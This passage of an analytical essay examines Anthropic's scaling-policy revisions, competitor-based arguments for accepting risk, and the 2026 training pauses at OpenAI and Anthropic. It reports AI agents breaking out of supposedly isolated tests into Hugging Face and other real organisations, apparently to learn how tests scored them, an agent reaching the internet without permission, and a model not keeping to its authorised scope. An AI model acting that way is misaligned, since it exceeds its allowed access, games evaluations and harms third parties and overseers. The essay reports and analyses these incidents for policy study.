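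The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an outside body that Anthropic consults about the policy. The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy.

Until 2026, Anthropic could do less than its policy required only if it had reason to believe that a rival was dangerous. Since then, it has had to delay only if it has strong evidence that its rivals are far behind or careful. If it doesn't know whether they are, neither commitment to delay applies, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell. In 1944, General Groves similarly put the burden of proof on those who doubted the German threat.

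The requirement about careful competitors is especially hard to meet because it covers all of them. If five rivals are close and each has an independent 80% chance of giving Anthropic strong evidence of its safety, the chance that all five do so is only about 33%. The commitment that applies when Anthropic leads is also easier to end than to trigger, because Anthropic must delay only if it has clear evidence of a lead but can resume as soon as it no longer believes the lead is significant.

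Sam Bowman's LeCun Test is to imagine a safety policy being applied by someone who thoroughly doubts AI safety concerns. Such a sceptic could probably apply version 3.0 without ever finding that it required a delay. The reporting rules would do better on the test, since they apply whatever the sceptic thinks of competitors.

### Why Anthropic gave up the promise to pause

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. The total risk from AI depends on several developers, so one company's strict policy cannot keep it low. If a careful company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, thinks governments are unlikely to solve the problem soon. Williams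 and Freund quote him: "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely".

This is a modest form of the arrive-first argument. Anthropic claims only that the world is better off with a careful company at the frontier, not that its models would protect the world from everyone else's. The claim may well be true, but if a company paused, all of its competitors would benefit, including the careful ones.

In the earlier example of arriving first, the shortcut raised the developer's chance of winning by ten percentage points and was justified only against rivals with a hazard above 14%. If those ten points came equally from a reckless rival with a hazard of 20% and a careful one with a hazard of 4%, the rivals' average hazard would be 12%. Taking the shortcut would then slightly increase the total risk, even though one rival is five times as dangerous as the other.

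Anthropic gives no such estimates in the policy. It writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. Version 3.4, from July 2026, still contains that sentence. In 2023 Anthropic required signs of an imminent catastrophe before it would loosen its restrictions. In 2024 it required at least that a rival be about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In 2026 it removed the promise altogether on the basis of a forecast.

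There is a good argument for acting on the forecast. If Anthropic had waited until a pause was due, it would have had to rewrite its rules with a model ready to sell and a competitor about to overtake it, and few people would have trusted its reasons. Changing the policy earlier gave outsiders time to object.

Anthropic's other main reason is that the old policy gave it an incentive not to find that a model had crossed a threshold, since that finding could oblige the company to build very costly safeguards or stop. Avoiding the finding could have given the public a misleadingly reassuring picture. This argument doesn't depend on whether rivals are careful, and Williams and Freund accept it.

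Version 2.2 tried to limit this incentive by requiring Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had the final say on safeguards and deployment, and they also had to answer for the cost of a delay. Tests for dangerous capabilities can also be vague, which leaves room for motivated reasoning.

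Effort and feasibility also mattered. According to Williams and Freund, Karnofsky emphasises how much effort the ASL-3 protections took, and says that security able to withstand the most capable states is not currently possible. That is a reason to stop promising a particular safeguard, but the old policy already required Anthropic to pause if it could not build its safeguards in time.

The effort that went into ASL-3 also counts in favour of the old rules. Anthropic says the policy succeeded in forcing it to do difficult work. Under version 3.0, it hopes to get the same effect from public goals, which it can miss without having to stop anything.

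### What Anthropic kept and added

Version 3.0 weakened promises about future models but, as Williams and Freund emphasise, lowered none of the safeguards already in place. Anthropic promises that, whatever competitors do, it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 measures, which include filters that block dangerous requests and controls against the theft of its models.

It also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says it will publicly grade its progress on these goals and try not to weaken any of them simply because it cannot meet them. By April 2026 it had met its goal of launching ambitious security research projects and had replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

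The other addition is a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover all of Anthropic's public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. It must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models make its contribution relatively small. The 2024 clause contained a similar promise, but it applied only if Anthropic lowered its safeguards.

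Version 3.0 has special rules for decisions that depend on rivals. If Anthropic thinks the industry's total risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by its small marginal risk, it must publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to encourage regulation. The policy requires both the board and the trust to approve the report only if marginal risk plays "a major role", although Williams and Freund describe this approval as necessary whenever a decision rests partly on marginal risk.

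These are better checks than anything in the 2024 footnote, and the trust is a more independent judge than the chief executive. But the policy does not define a "major" role or say who decides whether a role is major. This gives executives an incentive to describe competitors as one consideration among several, though it is weaker than the incentive they had under the old policy not to find that a model had crossed a threshold.

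Outside review is mandatory only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that a reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. Otherwise Anthropic sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to leave out. The company says there are no well-established organisations for such reviews. Williams and Freund reply that it could help create them by committing to use them.

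Later versions have strengthened some checks and weakened others. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers. In July it promised to disclose every redaction in the public reports, but it also stopped sharing fully unredacted reports with all staff who have ordinary clearance. At least 200 employees will see them, and the others will get versions with minimal redactions. Anthropic cites its growth and the sensitivity of some information, but the change leaves fewer people able to notice if a public report is misleading.

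Anthropic also made clear in April that it could pause for reasons the policy did not cover.

### The threshold for automated research

The rules about competitors attracted most of the attention, but version 3.0 also changed a threshold that Anthropic's models were approaching, the one for AI systems that can do AI research. Such systems could speed up the development of more dangerous ones, and if they had hidden aims, they could sabotage their own research.

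| Version | What the models must be able to do | What Anthropic plans to do then |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | Have ASL-3 security and make a case that it has reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Carry out security research, monitor its AI development closely, test its models' alignment and publish the results with outside review |
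| 3.4 (July 2026) | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or double the speed of AI progress | As in 3.0 |

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold. But it said that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed it was becoming harder, and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0 of the policy.

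The new threshold is much higher than the lower of the two research thresholds in version 2.1. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic had already used the two-years-in-one measure to define the upper one, so Anthropic dropped the lower threshold and roughly kept the upper. Reaching the lower threshold would have required Anthropic to make a case that the risks were acceptable, while a similar argument at the upper threshold is now a recommendation to the industry.

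Anthropic has adjusted the definition twice since then. In April it said on its website that the first adjustment did not significantly change the policy's substance, although it acknowledged "some substantive changes" in the changelog for the same version. In July it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools dramatically sped up progress but other factors slowed it by as much. Anthropic reasons that such a trend could simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway self-improvement.

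That is a reasonable definition of runaway self-improvement. But the two commitments to delay based on competitors' positions and the minimum requirement for outside review apply only to models that have crossed this threshold, so each time Anthropic narrows the definition, it postpones those obligations.

There are innocent explanations for the February change. A threshold that depends on subjective judgement is a poor one, and a model that can do a junior researcher's job isn't necessarily dangerous. Anthropic had also promised a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6 with the February announcement. Version 3.0 added a separate category for sabotage, which can apply well before AI progress doubles in speed. Outsiders therefore still get some of the analysis that the old threshold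 would have required.

None of these explanations depends on competitors. The collective action problem could justify asking less of a company once its model crosses a threshold, but it has no bearing on whether the model has crossed it. The argument about incentives also fits this threshold badly. Anthropic already had ASL-3 security, so the main new requirement that came with declaring the entry-level threshold crossed was to make a convincing case that its models were safe enough. Anthropic had little to fear from the declaration if it could make that case, and the public had good reason to know if it could not.

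Earlier revisions also relaxed rules that had become difficult to follow. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and the new policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic had also designed some tests without the required safety buffer, which was meant to give warning while a model was still well short of a threshold. The new policy replaced the fixed buffer with a more general requirement. Anthropic argued that a longer interval allowed better tests and that nobody could yet estimate the buffer reliably.

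In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the next AI Safety Level (ASL) before developing models at the current one. It never clearly defined ASL-4, and version 3.0 of the policy no longer mentions the ASL-4 standards. In May 2025, while all its models were still at ASL-2, Anthropic decided that the ASL-3 security standard need not cover employees with access to the systems that process its models' weights. It argued that theft by these few people would add little to the risks it was most worried about.

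Each revision had a technical reason, and some of the reasons were good. The revisions also went in a fairly consistent direction. To an outsider, that looks like a moving threshold, but it does not prove that anyone at Anthropic lost sight of the original standard.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Some critics say Anthropic broke a promise when it released version 3.0. They say employees had told them for years that the policy was binding, and one recalled hearing this more than a dozen times. Another said people had chosen careers because of the promise. Outsiders cannot check these private conversations, but the critics' understanding of the policy matched what Anthropic had published.

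Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic would pause alone, and that the company was responsible for that impression. But he denies that such a promise was the point of the policy. He says he always expected the first version to change fundamentally, as other new projects do, and that his earlier writing on such commitments discussed exceptions for cases where irresponsible developers race ahead. He also says he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom.

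Williams and Freund take a position between the two. They think the exception made the commitments conditional in principle, but that Anthropic gave the impression they were binding and failed to correct it.

The text of the first version supports the critics on the main point. "We commit to pause" is an explicit promise, and Anthropic wrote that it expected most updates to be incremental. Karnofsky privately expected bigger changes, but that doesn't alter what readers could reasonably conclude from those words. The exception allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules in response to a particular danger from someone else, but Anthropic withdrew the promise without claiming that the danger had arrived.

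In Anthropic's defense, it had always reserved the right to amend the policy with the board's approval. By its own assessments, no model had reached the point where the old rules required a pause. It therefore withdrew its promise to pause before that promise applied, which is less serious than breaking it. Critics reply that a promise offers little protection if the company can cancel it when keeping it starts to look burdensome.

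### An honest correction and a moving threshold

Williams and Freund's first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative. They worried most that Anthropic would become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible signal that the company took the danger seriously, and might have prompted governments to act. Publishing a report that the risk is unacceptably high while defending the model's release would not have the same effect.

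They became more positive after studying the policy more closely. They thought Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the exception when the time came, or dropped it and explained why. Anthropic would have lost its place at the frontier under the first option, and under the second it would have been tempted to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They prefer the third because it is honest about what the company would do. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause.

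Williams and Freund make a persuasive case for honesty, but it doesn't fully support the new policy. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can still go ahead by arguing that its marginal risk is small. That temptation remains, although the board and the trust may now have to approve the argument. Anthropic could also have kept the promise to pause and tightened the exception by stating what a competitor had to do and what evidence would establish it. Williams and Freund suggest other firm commitments it could have kept, such as minimum spending on the Roadmap's safety goals or getting the board's consent before releasing very capable models.

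The removal of the promise to pause looks mostly like an honest correction. Anthropic announced it, gave its reasons and stopped describing a commitment as firm when its leaders did not expect to keep it. The weakness is the lack of evidence about competitors. Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to compare its safeguards with theirs when it justifies a decision partly by marginal risk, but the policy contains no such comparison to support removing the promise, its largest concession to competitors.

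The replacement of the research threshold is a much clearer case of a moving threshold. Anthropic redefined the standard just as its models came close to it, and competitors were not the reason. The company said openly that the old threshold was difficult to apply, so it was not concealing a retreat. But the argument about competitors cannot justify this change, and a reader who judged version 3.0 only by that argument would miss it.

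Anthropic's reasoning also implies that it should press hard for rules that apply to all developers, since it holds that only such rules can solve the problem and that it cannot act alone. It has only partly accepted this duty. Williams and Freund think its efforts fall short of what this reasoning requires, though they recognise that the politics are difficult. Under the 2024 exception, Anthropic would have had to invest significantly in making the case to the US government. Version 3.0 calls for Anthropic to describe its advocacy when it relies on marginal risk, but sets no minimum for it.

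### The effect on other companies

Williams and Freund also fear that other developers will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own policies. When it appeared, eleven other companies had already adopted similar frameworks, many of them modelled on Anthropic's. A company that wants to drop its own promise to pause can now point out that Anthropic, the first to make one, has found it unrealistic. That company could drop its promise without copying the Risk Reports or the Roadmap, which Anthropic added partly to compensate.

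If that happened, Anthropic's forecast about careless competitors would come true partly because Anthropic had acted on it. A rival that weakened its safeguards would also make Anthropic less likely to have to delay, since Anthropic's commitment to match its competitors' delays applies only when all of those at the frontier are careful.

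## The training pauses of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause because it expected less careful companies to continue if it stopped. By the end of September, both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused part of their training, although no competitor had made a binding promise to wait. These pauses suggest that believing rivals are dangerous does not always erode a developer's standards. How strongly they suggest this depends on what the companies stopped, for how long, and why.

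### From the Hugging Face attack to the October restart

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, could hack. Between 11 and 13 July some of them broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test scored them.

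OpenAI said on 7 August that its model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Astra had played no part in the attack, but OpenAI paused any activities involving Astra that did not meet the company's new security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) that prepares models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it also held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Six days after that run restarted, OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers.

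On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the first in April. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk training environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks).

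OpenAI's broadest pause came in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run reached the internet without permission. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would also pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the internet incident to 2 September, probably an error for 20 September.

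Reinforcement learning and internal use of these models resumed on 1 October, without internet access during training. The pause therefore lasted between six and eleven days. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI first had teams of agents look for weaknesses in its defences, and fixed the ones they found. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, said on 22 October that they had found several more in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had since repaired all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. It appears that nobody outside OpenAI had to agree that it was ready to restart.

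On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

| What stopped | Trigger | How long | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: work with Astra that missed the new security requirements (August) | Astra's possible Critical hacking ability | Until the work met the requirements | Astra on release since 3 September |
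| OpenAI: reinforcement learning for models meant for release (August) | The Hugging Face attack and the security review after it | Two weeks | Resumed |
| OpenAI: largest planned reinforcement learning run (August) | As above | Until 28 August | Resumed |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments (summer) | Incidents in its own tests, and a wider security review | Several weeks | No restart date known |
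| OpenAI: other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models (September) | An agent's unauthorised internet access | 6–11 days | Resumed on 1 October, with training cut off from the internet |
| OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Internal safety tests | Open-ended | No release known |

During its pause, OpenAI made resuming work depend on its own safeguards, with no exception for a competitor that was catching up. Business Today quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, on how long staff would have to wait before continuing work that fell short of the new requirements: "As long as it takes to get there." OpenAI did not say that careless rivals made delay too dangerous. Its chief scientist mentioned similar systems being built elsewhere, but as something to prepare for.

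### Amodei's essay and the replies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for an industry-wide slowdown on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second is that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

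Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, he argues, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In the earlier arithmetic, the benefit of a delay is how far it lowers the developer's own hazard, *h*, and Amodei claims this benefit has grown. His argument doesn't require rivals to have become any safer.

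By "pacing" he means giving companies enough time to make their models safe, with outsiders confirming that they have done so. He does not mean a halt to training. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
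3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. That step makes a slowdown easier to verify but does not itself slow progress. The second and third steps contain the limits on speed, and they depend on other companies and governments. So in September Amodei still treated slower progress as a collective action problem, much as Anthropic had when it gave up its promise to pause.

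The phrase "pacing the frontier" is also the name of an open letter from employees of frontier AI companies, and Amodei's essay links to it. Employees have some influence because the companies compete to hire them. Amodei later wrote that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. If he is right, competition can sometimes raise safety standards, though he has an interest in thinking so.

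Sam Altman replied the same day. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier" and saying that OpenAI had discussed few other topics as much in recent weeks. He promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both, wrote that "Dario is right". But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. No company promised to train more slowly if the others did.

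Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagreed with the call. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he implied the industry didn't need to slow down, citing Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. Zuckerberg was arguing against a coordinated slowdown, but if his account is accurate, Meta also delayed a model on its own, which is too risky for a company according to the argument about rivals.

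Others questioned Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race to the bottom makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doesn't think the industry should regulate itself. A shared slowdown could preserve the leader's position, but the leader also has the most to lose if it slows down alone. Anthropic's interests are therefore about as consistent with a sincere proposal as with a cynical one.

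Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves, and control the pace of the frontier. He writes that Anthropic has taken voluntary first steps towards these principles, and that it has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He also says Anthropic's strategy was never to rush to build safe AI before others could build unsafe AI.

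Amodei rejects the arrive-first argument when the rival is another company but accepts it when the rival is a state. In the same essay, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and the first reason he gives is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the race between companies is still going on too. He says that Anthropic's effort to lead by example involves racing towards superintelligence, which induces others to race. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. He also concedes that setting an example works to some extent from behind, which weakens the argument that a developer has to lead.

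### Outside assessors at OpenAI

The main weakness of any argument about rivals is that developers know little about one another's safeguards. Embedded evaluators could help with this. If every company had evaluators who published their findings, a developer could no longer call a competitor reckless simply because it had seen none of the competitor's tests.

OpenAI already used outside testers, which it described in November 2025 as a protection against "self-confirmation". On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with four organisations for longer and deeper assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, their access may include unfinished versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems, and conversations with the staff responsible.

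Apollo Research has the most detailed published terms. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether its models might secretly work against their developers, and whether the company would notice. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

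METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. METR had proposed a broader survey. Transluce has six weeks to assess the alignment tests that OpenAI gives its models late in training, and cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but also plans to publish some findings.

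Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but denies that the arrangement fulfils Altman's pledge. The engagements are short, and the assessors cannot read the company's internal messages or talk to whomever they like. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the first task Amodei had given to embedded evaluators. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made similar criticisms, and said the arrangement made it easy for the company to hide things. They may hold a grudge, but they had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled auditors negotiating with OpenAI for small improvements in access after Altman had promised them much more.

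OpenAI calls this a first phase. It says the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge, which was stronger. The four organisations will probably still learn more about OpenAI's training than any competitor ever has. But a rival reading their reports could not tell whether OpenAI keeps its promises, because nobody has asked the organisations to check.

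OpenAI's internal checks may have changed as well. In December 2025 Altman advertised for a head of preparedness to apply the company's safety framework, and called the post "a critical role at an important time", according to the Greek news site Liberal. Press reports say that OpenAI disbanded the preparedness team about eight months later, which would have been the same summer as the pauses. Companies can move such work into other teams without doing less of it, so the reports do not prove that OpenAI cared less about preparedness, but they make it less clear who inside the company would object if a standard slipped.

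### China as the reason to keep going

President Trump rejected the calls to slow down within days of Amodei's essay. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that he said the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins". Later in September he said the country was not going to be "putting on brakes". In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) thinks Trump's instinct was right. The accord Trump signed that month asks companies for internal controls and outside auditors but is not legally enforceable.

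American officials have not always given China as their main reason for building AI quickly. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how a general concern about the misuse of advanced AI came to focus on China in 2021 and 2022. In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China. By December 2025, competition with China was a familiar argument in Congress for building AI quickly. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that American military, economic and scientific leadership might depend on winning at the AI frontier, and that China was meaningfully behind only in computing power.

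Anthropic makes much the same case in an essay that describes two possible futures for 2028. It writes that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task is to avoid squandering their advantage. In practice, that means keeping powerful chips away from China. Someone who believes that China is dangerous can therefore support export controls without wanting any American company to weaken its safeguards. Amodei's November essay, for example, combines slower frontier development with tight controls on chips.

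Kumari explains that Amodei's plan would let companies in democracies slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, because beyond that point Chinese projects could move ahead. She cites reports that the United States has 74% of the world's computing power and that its companies are months ahead in performance. But Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. If the lead is only months, American companies cannot slow down by that much and stay ahead unless the lead grows or China slows down too. Amodei thinks chip controls and better protection against theft could widen the lead over the next three to five years, which may be too late if the dangerous period begins within a year.

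He is also doubtful about a broad agreement with China, since each side would have an enormous incentive to cheat. He considers narrower agreements, such as a ban on certain dangerous uses or common tests for acute risks, more realistic. Any agreement would need either strong verification or a scope so limited that cheating would not bring a decisive military advantage. The United States and China made a modest start in September, when they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

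Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would have to be, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If AI did become powerful enough to outweigh those other factors, he sees little reason to assume that the United States would still control it. Anyone who uses the danger of a Chinese lead to justify risking catastrophe should be able to answer these questions.

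The China argument also combines separate claims. One is that the Chinese government would use powerful AI to dominate others. Another is that Chinese developers are careless, so their systems are more likely to escape control or help terrorists. No safety test could settle the first claim, just as none could settle Musk's old fear of Google. The second is about *r*, the rival's hazard, and outsiders can partly check it.

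There is little public evidence for the second claim. In an interview with ChinaTalk after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, Amodei discussed how readily the model produced information about biological weapons. Anyone can download R1, so others could test this. But the criticism came from a competitor and concerned an old model, so it is weak evidence of how Chinese developers test their current systems.

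Published safety frameworks don't settle the matter either. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine developers whose policies contained capability thresholds in 2025, and none of them was Chinese. This is a difference in what companies have publicly promised, but it is weaker evidence about what they do, since a company can test its models without publishing a policy, or publish one that commits it to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) used 65 criteria to work out what twelve companies had committed to.

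Chinese developers also work under government rules that their American competitors mostly do not face. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 that ByteDance and Alibaba, two of the largest, would disable custom humanlike AI agents because of new rules on such services. The rules show that the Chinese government is willing to restrict its own companies' products in the middle of a race, but they do not prove that those companies are careful about catastrophic risks, because they cover how people interact with AI and not the risk of losing control of it.

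Chinese officials could dismiss an American safety warning as a competitive move, just as Americans could dismiss a Chinese one. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, as calling Amodei's proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development". The proposal includes chip restrictions meant to hold China back, so this reading was not unreasonable.

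### What the pauses cost

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models with no assurance that Anthropic, Google or a Chinese developer would wait, and it still had a model on the market afterwards. The pauses therefore disprove the crudest version of the argument about rivals, that a careful company can never risk stopping.

The pauses are weaker evidence against the arrive-first argument, because that argument is compatible with short pauses. Suppose a pause lowers a developer's hazard from 4% to 3% and its chance of being first from 50% to 49%. By the break-even formula, skipping the pause would reduce the total risk only if the rival's hazard were above 53%. If a much longer pause lowered the chance of being first to 40% for the same gain in safety, the break-even would fall to 8%. These numbers are again illustrative, but a company that fully accepted the arrive-first argument would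 also have taken most of the 2026 pauses. The companies have not yet shown what they would do if caution could lose them the lead.

Both companies also had ordinary reasons to stop. A catastrophe would harm everyone, but when an agent breaks into another company, the consequences fall largely on the developer that runs it. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. California sued the company in November, and ITPro quotes the state's attorney general as alleging that about 80 incidents showed a "loss of control". Customers and insurers may also hold a developer responsible, whatever its rivals are doing. A pause for these reasons can still make the world safer, but it does not mean that the company has changed its mind about its competitors.

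Strategic Air Command similarly kept its armed bombers flying after the lower missile estimate and stopped only after the crash at Thule. In both cases, an accident changed what people did more quickly than evidence about the rival had. But the 2026 accidents may also have led to changes that outlasted the pauses. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access and spends heavily on monitoring them, and both measures continued after training resumed.

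The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain as a reaction to an accident. OpenAI gave up a planned release because of its own tests, before the model had harmed any customer, and set no public date for trying again. This is close to what a safety framework is supposed to achieve. The delay was easier to accept because OpenAI had started releasing GPT-6 Astra only a few weeks earlier, and because another failure after the summer's incidents would have been especially embarrassing. Even so, OpenAI took the risk that a competitor would overtake it during the delay.

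Pausing because of another company's accident would be a harder test. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. Anthropic's pause that summer may have been partly a response to OpenAI's accident, but Anthropic had also just discovered three break-ins by its own models, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have paused over OpenAI's accident alone.

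## How to tell evidence about rivals from an excuse

In each of the six cases, a belief about a rival affected how much danger people would accept. The beliefs varied in how accurate they were and how hard anyone tried to check them.

| Case | Belief about the rival | How people checked it | Whether it proved true | What changed | Whether it changed back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Germany might build an atomic bomb first | British intelligence, then the Alsos mission | A reasonable fear at first, but by 1944 Germany was far from a bomb | For many scientists, the purpose went from deterring Germany to defeating Japan | No |
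| Airborne alert | Soviet missiles would soon far outnumber American ones | Spy planes, satellites and a Soviet colonel | False in 1961, though the Soviet force was larger by about 1970 | The Air Force kept armed bombers in the air and accepted the risk of crashes | In 1968, after the Thule crash |
| Soviet biological weapons | The United States still had a secret offensive programme | Hardly at all until a Soviet team toured American sites in December 1991 | True until 1969, then false | Soviet leaders expanded a programme that the 1972 treaty banned | Yeltsin promised to obey the treaty in 1992, but the military institutes stayed closed to foreigners |
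| OpenAI's competitor clause | A rival might build a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI has announced no check | Unknown | OpenAI gave itself permission to lower its safeguards | No known use, and the permission probably still stands |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Less careful developers would carry on if Anthropic paused | Anthropic's policy contains no comparison of safeguards | Unsettled, because it was a forecast | Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause alone | No, though Anthropic has since paused some work |
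| Training pauses of 2026 | Others would soon build equally dangerous systems and might overtake a company that stopped | Very little, since companies see few of one another's safeguards | Unsettled | OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some training and tightened their safeguards | OpenAI resumed training and kept its new safeguards |

### Enemies and competitors

The historical cases concern weapons built against an enemy, while AI companies sell products alongside their competitors'. This difference matters most when the justification is deterrence. Joseph Rotblat worked on the bomb because he thought the threat of retaliation might stop Hitler from using one. An AI company can't make a rival's careless system safer by building another careless system. It can only hope to finish first, with a system that works as intended and protects everyone else.

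Evidence about a competitor is also easier to get, at least once its product is on sale. American analysts needed satellites to count Soviet missiles, but anyone with an account can test what a chatbot refuses to do. A developer that calls a rival's released model dangerous should therefore be able to show the tests it ran. It can't run such tests on systems that a rival uses only internally, which are nearly as hard to assess as Soviet missiles were.

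The two kinds of organisation also need the threat for different reasons. A weapons programme without an enemy has trouble getting money, so its managers have an interest in the threat lasting. An AI company's customers pay it whether or not its competitors are careless, so it needs a dangerous rival mainly to justify taking more risk. Correcting its belief about rivals might therefore change its safety standard more easily than the news about Germany changed the Manhattan Project.

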